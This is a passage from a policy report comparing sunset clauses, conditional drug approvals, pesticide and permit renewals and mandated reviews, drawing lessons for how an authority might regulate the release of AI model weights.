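The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about cyberattacks with each other and the government. The law reached its expiry date and lapsed in autumn 2025, during a government shutdown, although the White House and industry both wanted a long-term renewal (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). Congress later revived it for short periods. It lapsed a second time before the latest extension, which runs only until 11 December 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026).

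The dispute holding up a longer renewal shows how an expiry date shifts bargaining power. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. Paul could not have repealed the law alone, but he can make renewing it much harder. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035.

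None of this looks much like the learning Gersen hoped for. Repeated extensions of a few months leave little time to study how the law has worked, and leave companies unsure whether they will still be protected next year. Quandt's advice to make the threat of expiry real would not have helped here, since the threat was real and Congress still missed the date.

### A ban that did end

In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Some members proposed making the ban permanent, but Congress let it lapse in 2004. Gersen contrasts this with two other disputed temporary laws of the period. Congress extended President George W. Bush's tax cuts and renewed most of the expiring surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act.

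Because the 1994 weapons ban had an expiry date, its supporters needed a new majority to keep it, and opponents only had to block one. If the law had been permanent, opponents would have needed a majority to repeal it, and the ban might well have survived on the same evidence. Its lapse therefore does not prove that Congress had studied the ban and found it useless.

The ban also resembles a hold on model weights in that restoring it would not have undone what happened during the lapse. Congress had exempted weapons that people already owned, so a new ban on the same terms would have left every gun sold during the lapse in private hands. But guns are sold one at a time, so a ban restored after a year would still have prevented later sales, whereas a developer can publish a model's weights to everyone in a day.

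### Reviews with no expiry behind them

Lawmakers can avoid accidental lapses by requiring a review without setting an expiry date. Many EU laws contain review clauses of this kind, but their wording is often vague, so it is hard to tell how many of the promised evaluations took place. If a law doesn't specify a full evaluation, officials can publish a short progress report and reasonably claim to have complied.

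In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) seeks a middle option between a review clause and automatic expiry. He wants inspectors general, the US government's internal watchdogs, to check periodically whether the costs and benefits of major regulations match what agencies predicted. He suggests a pilot study first, to test whether such checks are worth the effort.

President Trump tried a stricter approach on 9 April 2025 with an executive order on energy regulation. The order required the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Energy and two energy commissions to add a "conditional sunset date" to many of their existing rules and to new ones made under the same laws, according to Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025). Before a rule expires, the agency must ask the public about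 the rule's costs and benefits. It can then let the rule expire or extend it by up to five years, according to Resources' *If Then Sunsetting Energy Regulations*.

In Texas, elected legislators decide whether an agency continues, whereas under the energy order agencies decide whether to keep their own rules. The president, who appoints most of the agencies' leaders, wants fewer rules. An agency that opposes a rule could therefore let it expire without defending a decision to repeal it. But an executive order cannot change an agency's legal duties, and Resources argues that agencies must still assess an existing rule before repealing it. Agencies that let rules lapse without this assessment would risk lawsuits.

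## Did conditionally approved drugs deliver the evidence they promised?

Congress and the American states often reached a renewal date with little new evidence because the expiring law had not required anyone to produce it. Drug regulators, by contrast, let a company sell a promising medicine early on the condition that it runs a further study, and they can withdraw the permission if the study fails or the company never delivers it. The American scheme has run since 1992, long enough for researchers to count how many companies kept their promise.

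### From a surrogate to full approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. It normally wants trials showing that a drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. These trials can take years, and during the AIDS crisis patients were dying while they waited. The FDA responded in 1992 by creating a faster route, called accelerated approval.

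To get accelerated approval from the FDA, a company must first show that its drug changes a surrogate measure, a laboratory result or scan that stands in for the benefit patients care about, such as the share of cancer patients whose tumours shrink. The effect must be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", according to the legal test quoted in FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), and the disease must be serious or life-threatening. If the FDA accepts the evidence, the company can start selling the drug but must also run a confirmatory study, which usually assigns patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment. If that study succeeds, the FDA converts the accelerated approval into a full one. If it fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

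An accelerated approval has no end date, so if the company never delivers the promised study, the drug stays on sale until the FDA acts. The FDA approves each use of a drug separately. A drug can lose approval for one use and stay on sale for the others, and most researchers count uses instead of drugs.

Selling a drug early can do a lot of good. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, received cancer drugs for 90 uses before the FDA had settled whether they worked. Together, these patients gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, with three of the uses accounting for 68 percent of the gain. Only 45 percent of the patients took a drug for a use in which trials showed longer survival, and 17 percent took one for a use that later lost its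 approval. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

A regulator who had insisted on full evidence would have protected the 17 percent but seriously harmed patients who needed one of the few very good drugs.

### How often the study arrives

Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 344 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2024. The FDA had converted 189 of them to full approval, 45 had been withdrawn and 110 were still pending. The group, which supports the scheme, notes that 87 of the pending approvals were less than five years old. Progress is slower outside cancer. RAPS, a professional body for people who work in drug regulation, reported on a study in which 28 of 50 non-cancer products still had only accelerated approval.

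Many confirmatory studies miss their deadlines. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined the 278 accelerated approvals granted up to the end of 2021. It found that 104 still had unfinished studies, and 35 of those had at least one study past its original completion date. For four of the 35, the delay was between five and nearly twelve years. From 2018 to 2021, public insurers spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue studies.

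A rate of 35 in 104 understates how often companies were late, because many of the unfinished studies weren't due yet. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, looked only at studies that companies had finished or should have finished by September 2021. Of these 100 studies, 54 were late. The FDA had allowed a median of three and a half years from approval. Half of the late studies eventually met the requirement, typically a year after the deadline, and 24 were still outstanding.

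A finished study may also leave open whether a drug helps patients live longer or better. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, 29 had full approval, 10 had lost approval and 7 were still pending. Only 20 of the 46 had been shown to help patients live longer or better, so the FDA must have fully approved at least nine without that evidence.

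The FDA often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) reports that, of the 48 conversions Liu and colleagues studied from 2013 to 2023, 40 percent were based on survival and 44 percent on how long patients lived before their cancer got worse. The second measure can be justified because many trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer progresses, which can make the trial understate how much the drug prolongs life. But a company that knows the regulator will accept another surrogate has less reason to run the longer survival study.

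Withdrawals seem to be getting faster, but studies disagree about conversions to full approval. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) compared cancer approvals from 1992–2013 with those from 2014–2024. The median time to full approval fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years, and the median time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 to 3.2 years. Some of the apparent improvement comes from shorter follow-up of the newer drugs. A drug approved in 2020 can count as a withdrawal in the 2024 figures only if it was withdrawn within four years, so the figures miss slower withdrawals. Liu and colleagues, who followed every drug in their main group for at least five years, also found that withdrawals had become faster, but that conversions had become slower.

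A late confirmatory study is a sign that the drug may be weak. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the drugs with the greatest benefit in confirmatory trials tended to reach full approval soonest. A company with a good drug wants the result, and a large benefit takes less time to detect. A regulator who automatically extends deadlines for missing studies is therefore likely to give more time to the weaker drugs.

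### After a study fails

In February 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, based on a small study (Fortune, 2023). Results from a larger trial, reported in March 2019, showed that the drug made no difference. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. The FDA withdrew Makena and its generic copies on 6 April 2023 (FDA, 2023), four years after the failed trial and twelve years after the approval. FDA staff had concluded that, given the drug's side effects, which include blood clots and depression, there was no reason to keep it on sale.

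Makena was the first drug with accelerated approval that the FDA formally forced off the market. Companies usually withdraw a drug or a use when the agency asks. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, count only three cases in which a company fought a proposed withdrawal. The first was Avastin, which lost its approval for breast cancer in 2011, 11 months after the proposal, but stayed on sale for other cancers. Makena took 30 months from proposal to withdrawal. Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, took seven months under the faster procedure that Congress created in 2022.

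Seven months is an improvement, but the count begins when the FDA proposes withdrawal, and the agency can take years to propose it. The FDA warned in July 2021 that more patients were dying on Pepaxto than on the comparison drug, but it did not formally end the approval until two and a half years later. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) describes a study of four cancer drug uses whose approvals were withdrawn between 1 and 47 months after bad results.

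Some doctors stop choosing a drug after a negative trial without waiting for the regulator to act. RAPS reported on research into several cancer drugs that later lost their FDA approval. Before the negative trials were published, doctors chose these drugs for 35.5 percent of the treatments they started. Between publication and withdrawal, the share was less than half that, at 15.7 percent, though doctors were still starting some patients on drugs that had just failed.

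The FDA can also keep a drug on the market after its confirmatory trial fails. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that destroys children's muscles. Its trial missed its main goal, but families valued smaller improvements, such as getting up from the floor more quickly. The FDA gave it full approval for children who could walk and accelerated approval for those who couldn't. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded in 2025 that the company stop shipping the drug, then allowed shipments to resume for children who could walk. In January 2026 it removed the approval for children who couldn't walk, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026).

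By the time a study fails, some people depend on the drug and will campaign to keep it. An authority reviewing a published AI model could expect similar campaigns from businesses that had built on it.

### Europe's one-year permissions

The European Union's conditional marketing authorisation also rests on incomplete evidence and obliges the company to supply more, but it expires after one year unless it is renewed. The company has to apply for renewal each year. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the application and advises the European Commission, which decides.

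A company that delivers none of the promised evidence is meant to lose its authorisation automatically, but EU rules keep the authorisation in force while a renewal application is pending, provided the company applied on time. This continuation pending review means that a slow decision favours the company.

In 2017, the EMA reviewed the scheme's first ten years. Of 30 conditional authorisations, 11 had become standard after about four years on average. Companies had given up 2 for commercial reasons, and 17 were still conditional. Missing or disappointing evidence had never led to a drug's removal at the annual deadline.

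Translarna shows how long renewals can go on. The EU conditionally authorised it in July 2014 for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A confirmatory trial missed its main goal in 2015, but the EU renewed the authorisation and asked for another trial, which also missed its main goal, in 2022. The EMA's expert committee advised against renewal in September 2023 and confirmed that advice in January 2024. The Commission then asked the committee to reconsider, and it reached the same view twice more. The Commission ended the authorisation in March 2025, 18 months after the committee first advised against renewal.

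The committee acted faster on Blenrep, another drug for multiple myeloma. The EU authorised it conditionally in August 2020. In November 2022 a trial failed to show that it delayed the cancer longer than an existing treatment. The committee advised against renewal in September 2023, and the authorisation ended in February 2024. Losing the authorisation did not stop the company from returning with better evidence. Two later trials found that Blenrep worked well in combination with other drugs, and the EU authorised those combinations in July 2025.

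| Drug | Permission granted | First failed confirmatory study | Permission ended | Gap between failure and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makena (US) | February 2011 | March 2019 | April 2023 | About 4 years |
| Pepaxto (US) | February 2021 | July 2021 | February 2024 | About 2½ years |
| Translarna (EU) | July 2014 | October 2015 | March 2025 | About 9½ years |
| Blenrep (EU) | August 2020 | November 2022 | February 2024 | About 15 months |

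Four cases are too few to show which system is faster, but the annual expiry date clearly guarantees little. In the United States, where Blenrep's approval had no expiry date, the manufacturer began withdrawing the drug within weeks of the failed trial because the FDA asked it to. The regulator's willingness to act and the company's willingness to comply without a dispute probably matter more than the date.

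Ordinary EU authorisations have had expiry dates too. They last five years, after which the EMA reassesses the drug's benefits and risks. If the Commission renews an authorisation, it normally becomes permanent. In 2023 the Commission proposed making most authorisations permanent from the start. Regulators already monitor side effects continuously and can reopen a case whenever a problem appears, so the five-year review often adds little besides paperwork.

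EU law also has a provision that officials call the sunset clause. An authorisation lapses if the company doesn't put the drug on the market within three years, or later stops selling it for three years in a row. Regulators can make exceptions for public health reasons. This is close to an expiry date on an unused permission to release model weights. It is also the simplest kind of expiry to administer, because the authority only has to check whether the company has sold the drug, and few patients depend on a drug that isn't on sale.

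### Starting the study before the sale

Approval itself often delays confirmatory studies. Once a doctor can prescribe a drug, patients have little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. The company is already earning money from the drug and may have little to gain from a study that could end its sales.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require a confirmatory study "to be underway prior to approval", or within a set time afterwards. Companies must now report progress about every six months instead of every year. The FDA can also set enrolment targets and use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if a company misses them.

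In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA explained when it will generally consider a confirmatory study to be under way. The study must have a realistic completion date, the company's progress must make that date credible, and patients must have started to enrol. If the agency expects patients to be unwilling to enrol once the drug is on sale, it may require enrolment to be complete before approval.

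The FDA first used the new power in March 2024, when it refused to approve odronextamab, a treatment for two kinds of lymphoma, according to BioCentury's *First complete response letter for lack of confirmatory trial enrollment*. The manufacturer, Regeneron (2024), said enrolment in the confirmatory trials was the only obstacle and the FDA had raised no problem with the drug's safety or effectiveness. Companies appear to have been preparing for this. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* found that 10 of the 11 new drugs given accelerated approval in 2023 had a confirmatory study finished or under way.

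Starting the confirmatory study early does seem to produce results sooner. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that, in FDA data on cancer drugs, full approval took an average of 3 years when the study was already running at the time of accelerated approval and 4.9 years when it began later. A study that starts before accelerated approval will naturally finish sooner after it. Companies may also start early when they are confident in the drug, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

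The share of cancer approvals with a study already under way rose from 63 percent in 1992–2013 to 85 percent in 2014–2024, according to IntuitionLabs. It is too early to credit the 2022 law with much of this rise, because most of the second period came before the law, and the FDA had told companies in 2014 that it expected either a running study or an agreed plan for one. Still, most of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed welcomed the law's requirement. Insurers were tired of waiting for evidence, and manufacturers found it easier to recruit patients before the drug went on sale.

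The rule is harder on small companies. In September 2025 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 patients in the United States. Its developer had planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that it would receive only upon approval. The FDA let the developer start enrolling patients after approval, in early 2026. The agency's draft guidance allows such exceptions, particularly for rare diseases.

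### A temporary ban that became permanent

Drug law also has temporary bans, which are closer to a hold on model weights than a conditional approval is. American traffickers used to slightly alter the chemistry of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, to make substances that weren't yet illegal. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used an emergency power to ban the whole family of "fentanyl-related substances", including many that nobody had yet made. The ban could last two years and be extended for one more while officials worked on a permanent ban.

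Congress extended the ban in 2020 and then kept extending it, often in bills to keep the government funded. One extension in early 2022 lasted three weeks. In July 2025 the HALT Fentanyl Act made the ban permanent.

Supporters of the ban had a good argument, since banning the substances one at a time had failed. But scientists objected that some members of the family might be harmless or even useful as antidotes. The temporary ban's strict licensing rules were slowing the research that could have shown where it was too broad. Congress partly addressed this in the 2025 law by easing the rules for researchers.

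The assault weapons ban expired because its supporters couldn't assemble a majority to renew it. Legislators renewed the fentanyl ban at every deadline, probably because few of them wanted to explain why they had let an opioid become legal. A hold on a model that people associate with biological weapons could easily keep being renewed too. If the authority also kept outside researchers away from the model, there would be no more evidence at renewal than when the hold began.

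### Applying this to model weights

Withdrawing a drug works because patients take it one dose at a time. Suppose 1,000 new patients a month start taking a drug that does nothing. The confirmatory study takes three years and the regulator takes another year to act on it, so 48,000 people receive the drug. Acting within a month would have spared 11,000 of them. A quick decision after a bad study would achieve much less for the weights of a hypothetical model, Heron, because the people most determined to misuse the model could have downloaded it in the first week.

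Bad news about an AI model also reaches people who want to misuse it. Many doctors stopped prescribing the failed cancer drugs before the FDA acted, because they wanted their patients to get better. Publishing a study that shows Heron is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks might persuade hospitals to stop using it, but it would also alert criminals to what the model can do.

A regulator also loses leverage earlier with open weights than with drugs. Edward Cliff, one of Liu's co-authors, says the FDA gives up significant leverage when it converts an accelerated approval to a full one, because it then becomes harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug. Until then, the company has sales to lose, whereas a developer of open weights has far less to lose once it has published them.

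Conditional approval suits hosted access much better than released weights, because the authority can have a hosted model switched off if a promised study fails or isn't delivered. Even then, the European cases suggest that the authority should avoid letting access continue without an end date while it decides.

The 2022 reform is the better precedent for decisions on publishing weights, but an authority would have to go further than Congress did. A drug study that is still under way at approval can help because the regulator can act on the result. A study of Heron completed six months after publication can guide decisions about other models and help warn defenders, but it comes too late to keep Heron's weights private. The study should therefore be finished before publication, at least for the harms that would justify withholding the weights.

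Testing Heron before its release would be difficult. Approving a drug makes it harder to recruit patients for a trial, whereas most research on AI models, as the NTIA noted, uses models that are already public. Somebody would have to pay outsiders to test Heron while it was still private, and the cost would be hardest on small developers, as it is on small drug companies. But the FDA could make an exception for Forzinity only because it can still stop sales if the trial goes badly, and nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded.

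## What happens when environmental permits and standards come up for renewal?

Pesticide law has a rule like the EU one that keeps a drug on sale while officials consider its renewal, and officials have relied on the pesticide rule for years at a time. Governments put end dates on pesticide approvals and water pollution permits, and review dates on air quality standards, because scientists keep learning about chemicals after people start using them. These schemes cover hundreds or thousands of decisions, so they can show what happens when more reviews fall due than the staff can finish.

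### How European pesticide approvals work

A pesticide's active substance is the ingredient that kills the weed, insect or fungus. The European Commission approves active substances for the whole EU, and each country then authorises the products that contain them. A first approval lasts up to ten years and a renewal up to fifteen. In *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission* (2025), the General Court explains that lawmakers limited these periods so that substances that might prove unacceptably risky would not simply stay on the market.

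The manufacturer must apply for renewal at least three years before the approval expires. One national authority drafts an assessment, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) coordinates a review of it and may ask the manufacturer for more data. National officials vote on the Commission's proposal, and the Commission makes the final decision. The European Commission's staff document *Simplification Omnibus Package* (2025) acknowledges that the authorities frequently miss the legal deadlines.

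Article 17 of the EU's pesticide regulation requires the Commission to extend an approval that is likely to expire before the renewal procedure ends, provided the delay is beyond the manufacturer's control. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, explains this rule in a decision on such extensions. The manufacturer doesn't have to ask for the extension.

In December 2025, 210 active substances were going through renewal, according to the European Commission. Fewer than that were running on extensions, because companies apply early and some substances had not yet reached their end dates. Extensions can be long. PAN Europe, a network of groups that campaign against pesticides, says in *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides* that many substances stay on the market for up to ten years after their first approval should have ended.

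### Glyphosate and the three court rulings

The weedkiller glyphosate has gone through every stage of this system, as the dates in the General Court's judgment show.

| Decision | What the EU did | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | Approved glyphosate, from July 2002 | 30 June 2012 |
| May 2011 | Listed it under a new regulation | 31 December 2015 |
| October 2015 | Extended the approval | 30 June 2016 |
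| June 2016 | Extended it again | 31 December 2017 at the latest |
| December 2017 | Renewed it | 15 December 2022 |
| December 2022 | Extended it | 15 December 2023 |
| November 2023 | Renewed it | 15 December 2033 |

The EU first renewed its approval of glyphosate more than five years after the original end date. By then glyphosate was politically contentious. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while the European Food Safety Authority thought it unlikely to cause cancer. National governments would not support a long renewal, so the Commission settled for a five-year one.

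The next decision was late despite the shorter term. The manufacturers had to apply again by December 2019, only two years after the renewal. In March 2022 EFSA asked them for more information, and in May it announced that its conclusions would be late. If a full assessment takes about four years, an authority that grants five-year approvals is almost always working on the next renewal. An authority that renewed a hold on the hypothetical model Heron every three months could have the same problem if its tests took four months.

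Three environmental associations challenged the European Commission's extensions of the approvals for glyphosate and two fungicides, boscalid and dimoxystrobin. By then the Commission had extended glyphosate's approval four times, boscalid's five times and dimoxystrobin's six times. On 19 November 2025 the General Court ruled for the associations in all three cases. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the rulings, *Plant protection products* (2025), extensions are temporary and exceptional, and the Commission may not grant them automatically. It must estimate how long each renewal will take and extend the approval for that long, instead of granting repeated short extensions.

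The Commission had argued that the delay was beyond the control of glyphosate's manufacturers, since they had submitted an admissible application and a great deal of data. The General Court replied that a company can meet every deadline and still cause a delay by supplying inadequate data. It found that the Commission had never examined what data was missing or how much time the gaps had added, though it did not find that the manufacturers had caused a delay in this way.

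Without such a check, a company can profit from a poor application, because it keeps selling the product while officials wait for better data. When the EU finally refused to renew dimoxystrobin, farmers had spent the extra years using a fungicide that failed its review. PAN Europe had complained to the Commission about systematic extensions as early as January 2018. But the ruling came almost two years after the disputed glyphosate extension had run out, and it left glyphosate's renewal to 2033 in place. PAN Europe says the Commission kept proposing extensions after the ruling.

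A rule like Article 17 would be dangerous for an unused permission to publish Heron's weights. If the permission expired in July and the authority was late in deciding whether to renew it, the developer could publish in September based on the old tests.

### Dropping the end dates

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed that most approvals of active substances should no longer expire. Exceptions would include "candidates for substitution", which are substances that regulators want farmers to replace because of their worrying properties. The Commission could select other substances for a full renewal or for a targeted reassessment, which would examine only part of the evidence. It would also keep its power to review any approval when new evidence appears. National authorisations of the products would still expire.

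The Commission argues that under scheduled renewal, officials spend as long rechecking a substance nobody has doubts about as one that new research has called into question, and applications for newer and possibly safer products wait in the same queue. It says the authorities have now fully assessed every approved substance at least once, and it expects the change to save €49.6 million a year on non-biological substances, largely in manufacturers' fees and paperwork.

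Critics doubt that reviews would happen without an end date. According to the consumer group foodwatch (2025), only the Commission could put substances forward for review, and it would have no deadline for doing so. The Commission says it would consult EFSA and consider requests from national governments, but considering a request is a weak duty. An end date also forces the manufacturer to produce an up-to-date file, whereas without one somebody else has to find enough evidence to justify opening a review.

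PAN Europe's *Pesticide Action Network raises alarm over 49 pesticides facing unlimited approval* (2026) reports an analysis by its French member Générations Futures, which found that 49 synthetic pesticides, including glyphosate, would gain unlimited approval if the proposal took effect on 1 January 2027.

A less drastic remedy for the backlog is to hire more staff. EFSA's director said in written replies of May 2026, quoted by PAN Europe, that about 50 more staff and a matching budget could clear it within three years. If each cost €200,000 a year, they would cost €10 million a year in total, about a fifth of the savings the Commission expects from abandoning routine renewals. More staff at EFSA might not remove every delay, because national authorities write the first assessments. Still, the director's estimate suggests that the EU is missing its deadlines partly because it hasn't paid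 for the reviews it promised.

National governments have taken a middle position. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026) reports that on 30 September these governments backed unlimited approval only for low-risk substances. Other substances would be approved for 15 years at first and for 25 years at each renewal, with exceptions. A substance approved in 2027 and renewed on time would be reviewed in 2042 and 2067.

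According to *X Marks The Spot* (Thin, 2026), the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the proposal want to go further than the Commission. *Bekämpningsmedel på obestämd tid* (Sandin, 2026) reports that their colleagues have struggled to agree on a compromise. On 23 November, 52 learned societies and medical organisations from 16 countries called for an independent evaluation of the health risks. A day later, *Pesticides* (Boursorama, 2026) reported that Parliament would not vote until 2027.

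Meanwhile, the existing system has nearly stopped producing decisions. PAN Europe's *More delay in EU’s protection against hazardous pesticides* (2026) describes more than a year of standstill in the meetings where governments vote on pesticides. In late September, governments banned one substance, buprofezin, but left the fungicide flutolanil approved.

### American pesticides

Most American pesticide registrations have no end date, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review each pesticide every 15 years. It had until 1 October 2022 to finish the first round of reviews for older products. It completed most of them, but many of its decisions were interim and postponed the question of harm to endangered species. Congress then moved the deadline to 1 October 2026. A pesticide stays registered even if the EPA misses the deadline for reviewing it.

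In June 2022 a federal appeals court rejected the EPA's finding that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, and that September the agency withdrew its entire interim decision on the chemical. Glyphosate stayed on sale under its old registration. When a review fails under a system like this, the product returns to the status it had before the review began.

The EPA also grants conditional approvals, called conditional registrations. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had no reliable system for tracking whether companies had sent the promised data on time. Drug regulators, by contrast, know which confirmatory studies are late. The EPA could not even establish how many conditional registrations there were, because staff had used the label for products that didn't fit the legal definition. Its database also still listed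 registrations as conditional after companies had supplied all the required data.

One conditional registration did end quickly. In 2008 the EPA registered the insecticide flubendiamide on the condition that Bayer would give up the registration if the agency later found unreasonable harm to the environment. The EPA found such harm in January 2016, because the chemical was building up in water and threatening small aquatic animals. Bayer refused to give up the registration, so the EPA cancelled it for breach of the condition, and the agency's appeals board upheld the cancellation that July. The hearing was short because the judges mainly had to decide whether Bayer had broken its agreement, without reopening the whole scientific dispute. Farmers could still use the flubendiamide they had already bought.

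### Dicamba: when the product is already on the farm

Dicamba is an old weedkiller that can evaporate after spraying and drift onto neighbouring fields. Monsanto developed soybeans and cotton that tolerate it, so that farmers could spray it over growing crops and kill only the weeds. In November 2016 the EPA approved this use under a two-year sunset clause.

In 2017, the first full season, state officials opened about 2,700 investigations into damaged crops. A weed scientist at the University of Missouri estimated that dicamba had injured 3.6 million acres of soybeans. Because the approval was limited to two years, the EPA had to decide again with much better evidence, which is part of what Gersen hopes temporary laws will achieve. In October 2018 the agency extended the approval for two more years, with tighter limits on who could spray and when.

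In June 2020, in the middle of the spraying season, a federal appeals court struck down the approvals of three dicamba products because the EPA had understated some risks and ignored others. Five days later the EPA ended ordinary sales but let farmers use the dicamba they already had until 31 July. Opponents asked the court to block this continued use, but the court refused.

The EPA approved dicamba again in October 2020, this time for five years. In February 2024 a federal court in Arizona struck down that approval too, because the agency had skipped a required public comment period. The EPA again issued an order on existing stocks, which allowed dealers to sell what was already in the supply chain and farmers to spray it into the summer. No approval covered this use in the 2025 season, but in February 2026 the EPA approved it again for two growing seasons.

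The expiry dates made the EPA review dicamba again but never removed it from the market. Courts removed it twice, both times when farmers already had stocks of it. The EPA had some reason to let farmers use up those stocks. Farmers had planted seed bred for this weedkiller, and a sudden ban would have left them with large quantities of it to store or dispose of. European law also allows a limited period for using up stocks after a refusal. According to Thin, the Commission's proposal would let countries allow up to three years if farmers have no alternative.

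Businesses that had built products on Heron would ask for the same kind of grace period if an authority withdrew its permission. Ending pesticide sales eventually ends the spraying because farmers use up their stock, but running a copy of Heron doesn't use it up. An order allowing continued use of existing copies would therefore have no natural end, and enforcing a ban on their use would depend on finding them.

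### Water permits that outlive their end dates

Permits under American water law also routinely stay in force while they await review. A factory or sewage works that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, which lasts at most five years. Regular renewal is meant to tighten the limits as treatment technology improves. If the operator applies for renewal at least 180 days before the permit expires and the authority hasn't decided by the expiry date, a federally issued permit stays in force on its old terms. Most states that run their own programmes have a similar rule. Officials call such a permit "administratively continued".

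The rule protects operators from the regulator's failures. A city can't switch off its sewage works just because the regulator is short of staff. However, the operator has little reason to hurry, since a new permit will probably be stricter and more expensive to meet.

Merrimack Station, a coal-fired power plant in New Hampshire, received a permit in 1992 that expired in 1997. The EPA did not issue a replacement until 2020. For those 23 years the plant operated under the expired permit, drawing cooling water from the Merrimack River and returning it warmer, while the EPA, the owner and environmental groups argued over whether it needed cooling towers. By 2020, the plant was running for only a small part of the year.

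Merrimack was an extreme case, but expired permits have been common for decades. In the late 1990s the EPA set a goal of reducing them to 10 percent of permits for major facilities. The country had about 6,700 such facilities, so several hundred would have been operating on old terms even if the agency had succeeded.

An operator who never applies for renewal loses the permit, so the date still makes companies file their paperwork on time. The authority faces no comparable consequence for being late.

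### Suing over a missed review

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its national limits for common air pollutants every five years. Unlike most review clauses in EU laws, this one is enforceable, because anyone can sue the EPA for missing a mandatory deadline and a judge can order it to decide by a particular date.

In 1978 the EPA set a limit for lead in the air, under a law that called for a review every five years. The agency studied new research around 1990 but did not complete a formal review. In 2004 environmentalists in Missouri, where families lived beside a large lead smelter, sued. A federal judge ordered the agency to finish the review, and in October 2008 it cut the limit to a tenth of the old one. By then, studies had linked lead to lower intelligence in children at much smaller doses than scientists had recognised in 1978.

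The EPA was also under court-ordered deadlines when it set the first limit on fine particles in 1997, revised it in 2012, and set the ozone limit of 2015. The lawsuits worked because the statute set a definite interval and gave outsiders the right to enforce it. But suing is slow, and it helps only if some group has the money and interest to sue. Judges can order the EPA to make a decision, but they can't tell it what to decide. An agency in a hurry can also meet a deadline by doing a worse review.

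That may have happened in 2020. The EPA wanted to finish reviewing its limits on ozone and fine particles by the end of that year. In 2018 it dismissed its panel of specialists on particles and decided not to form one for ozone. It kept both limits unchanged in December 2020, close to the five-year deadline for ozone. Under a new president, the agency reopened the particle decision, and in 2024 it lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. The change of president probably explains part of the difference, but outside experts also had fewer chances to challenge the first decision.

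### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a much better record. Governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. They suspected that this might not be enough, so the treaty requires expert panels to assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years, and allows member governments to then tighten the controls through an "adjustment".

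An adjustment is quicker than an ordinary treaty change, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments first try to agree unanimously. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries. The new limits bind every member, including any that voted against them, six months after formal notice. Governments have always reached agreement without a vote. Adding a new chemical to the treaty still requires an amendment and ratification.

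Governments used the procedure almost immediately. In 1990 they replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. In 2007 they accelerated the phase-out of the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

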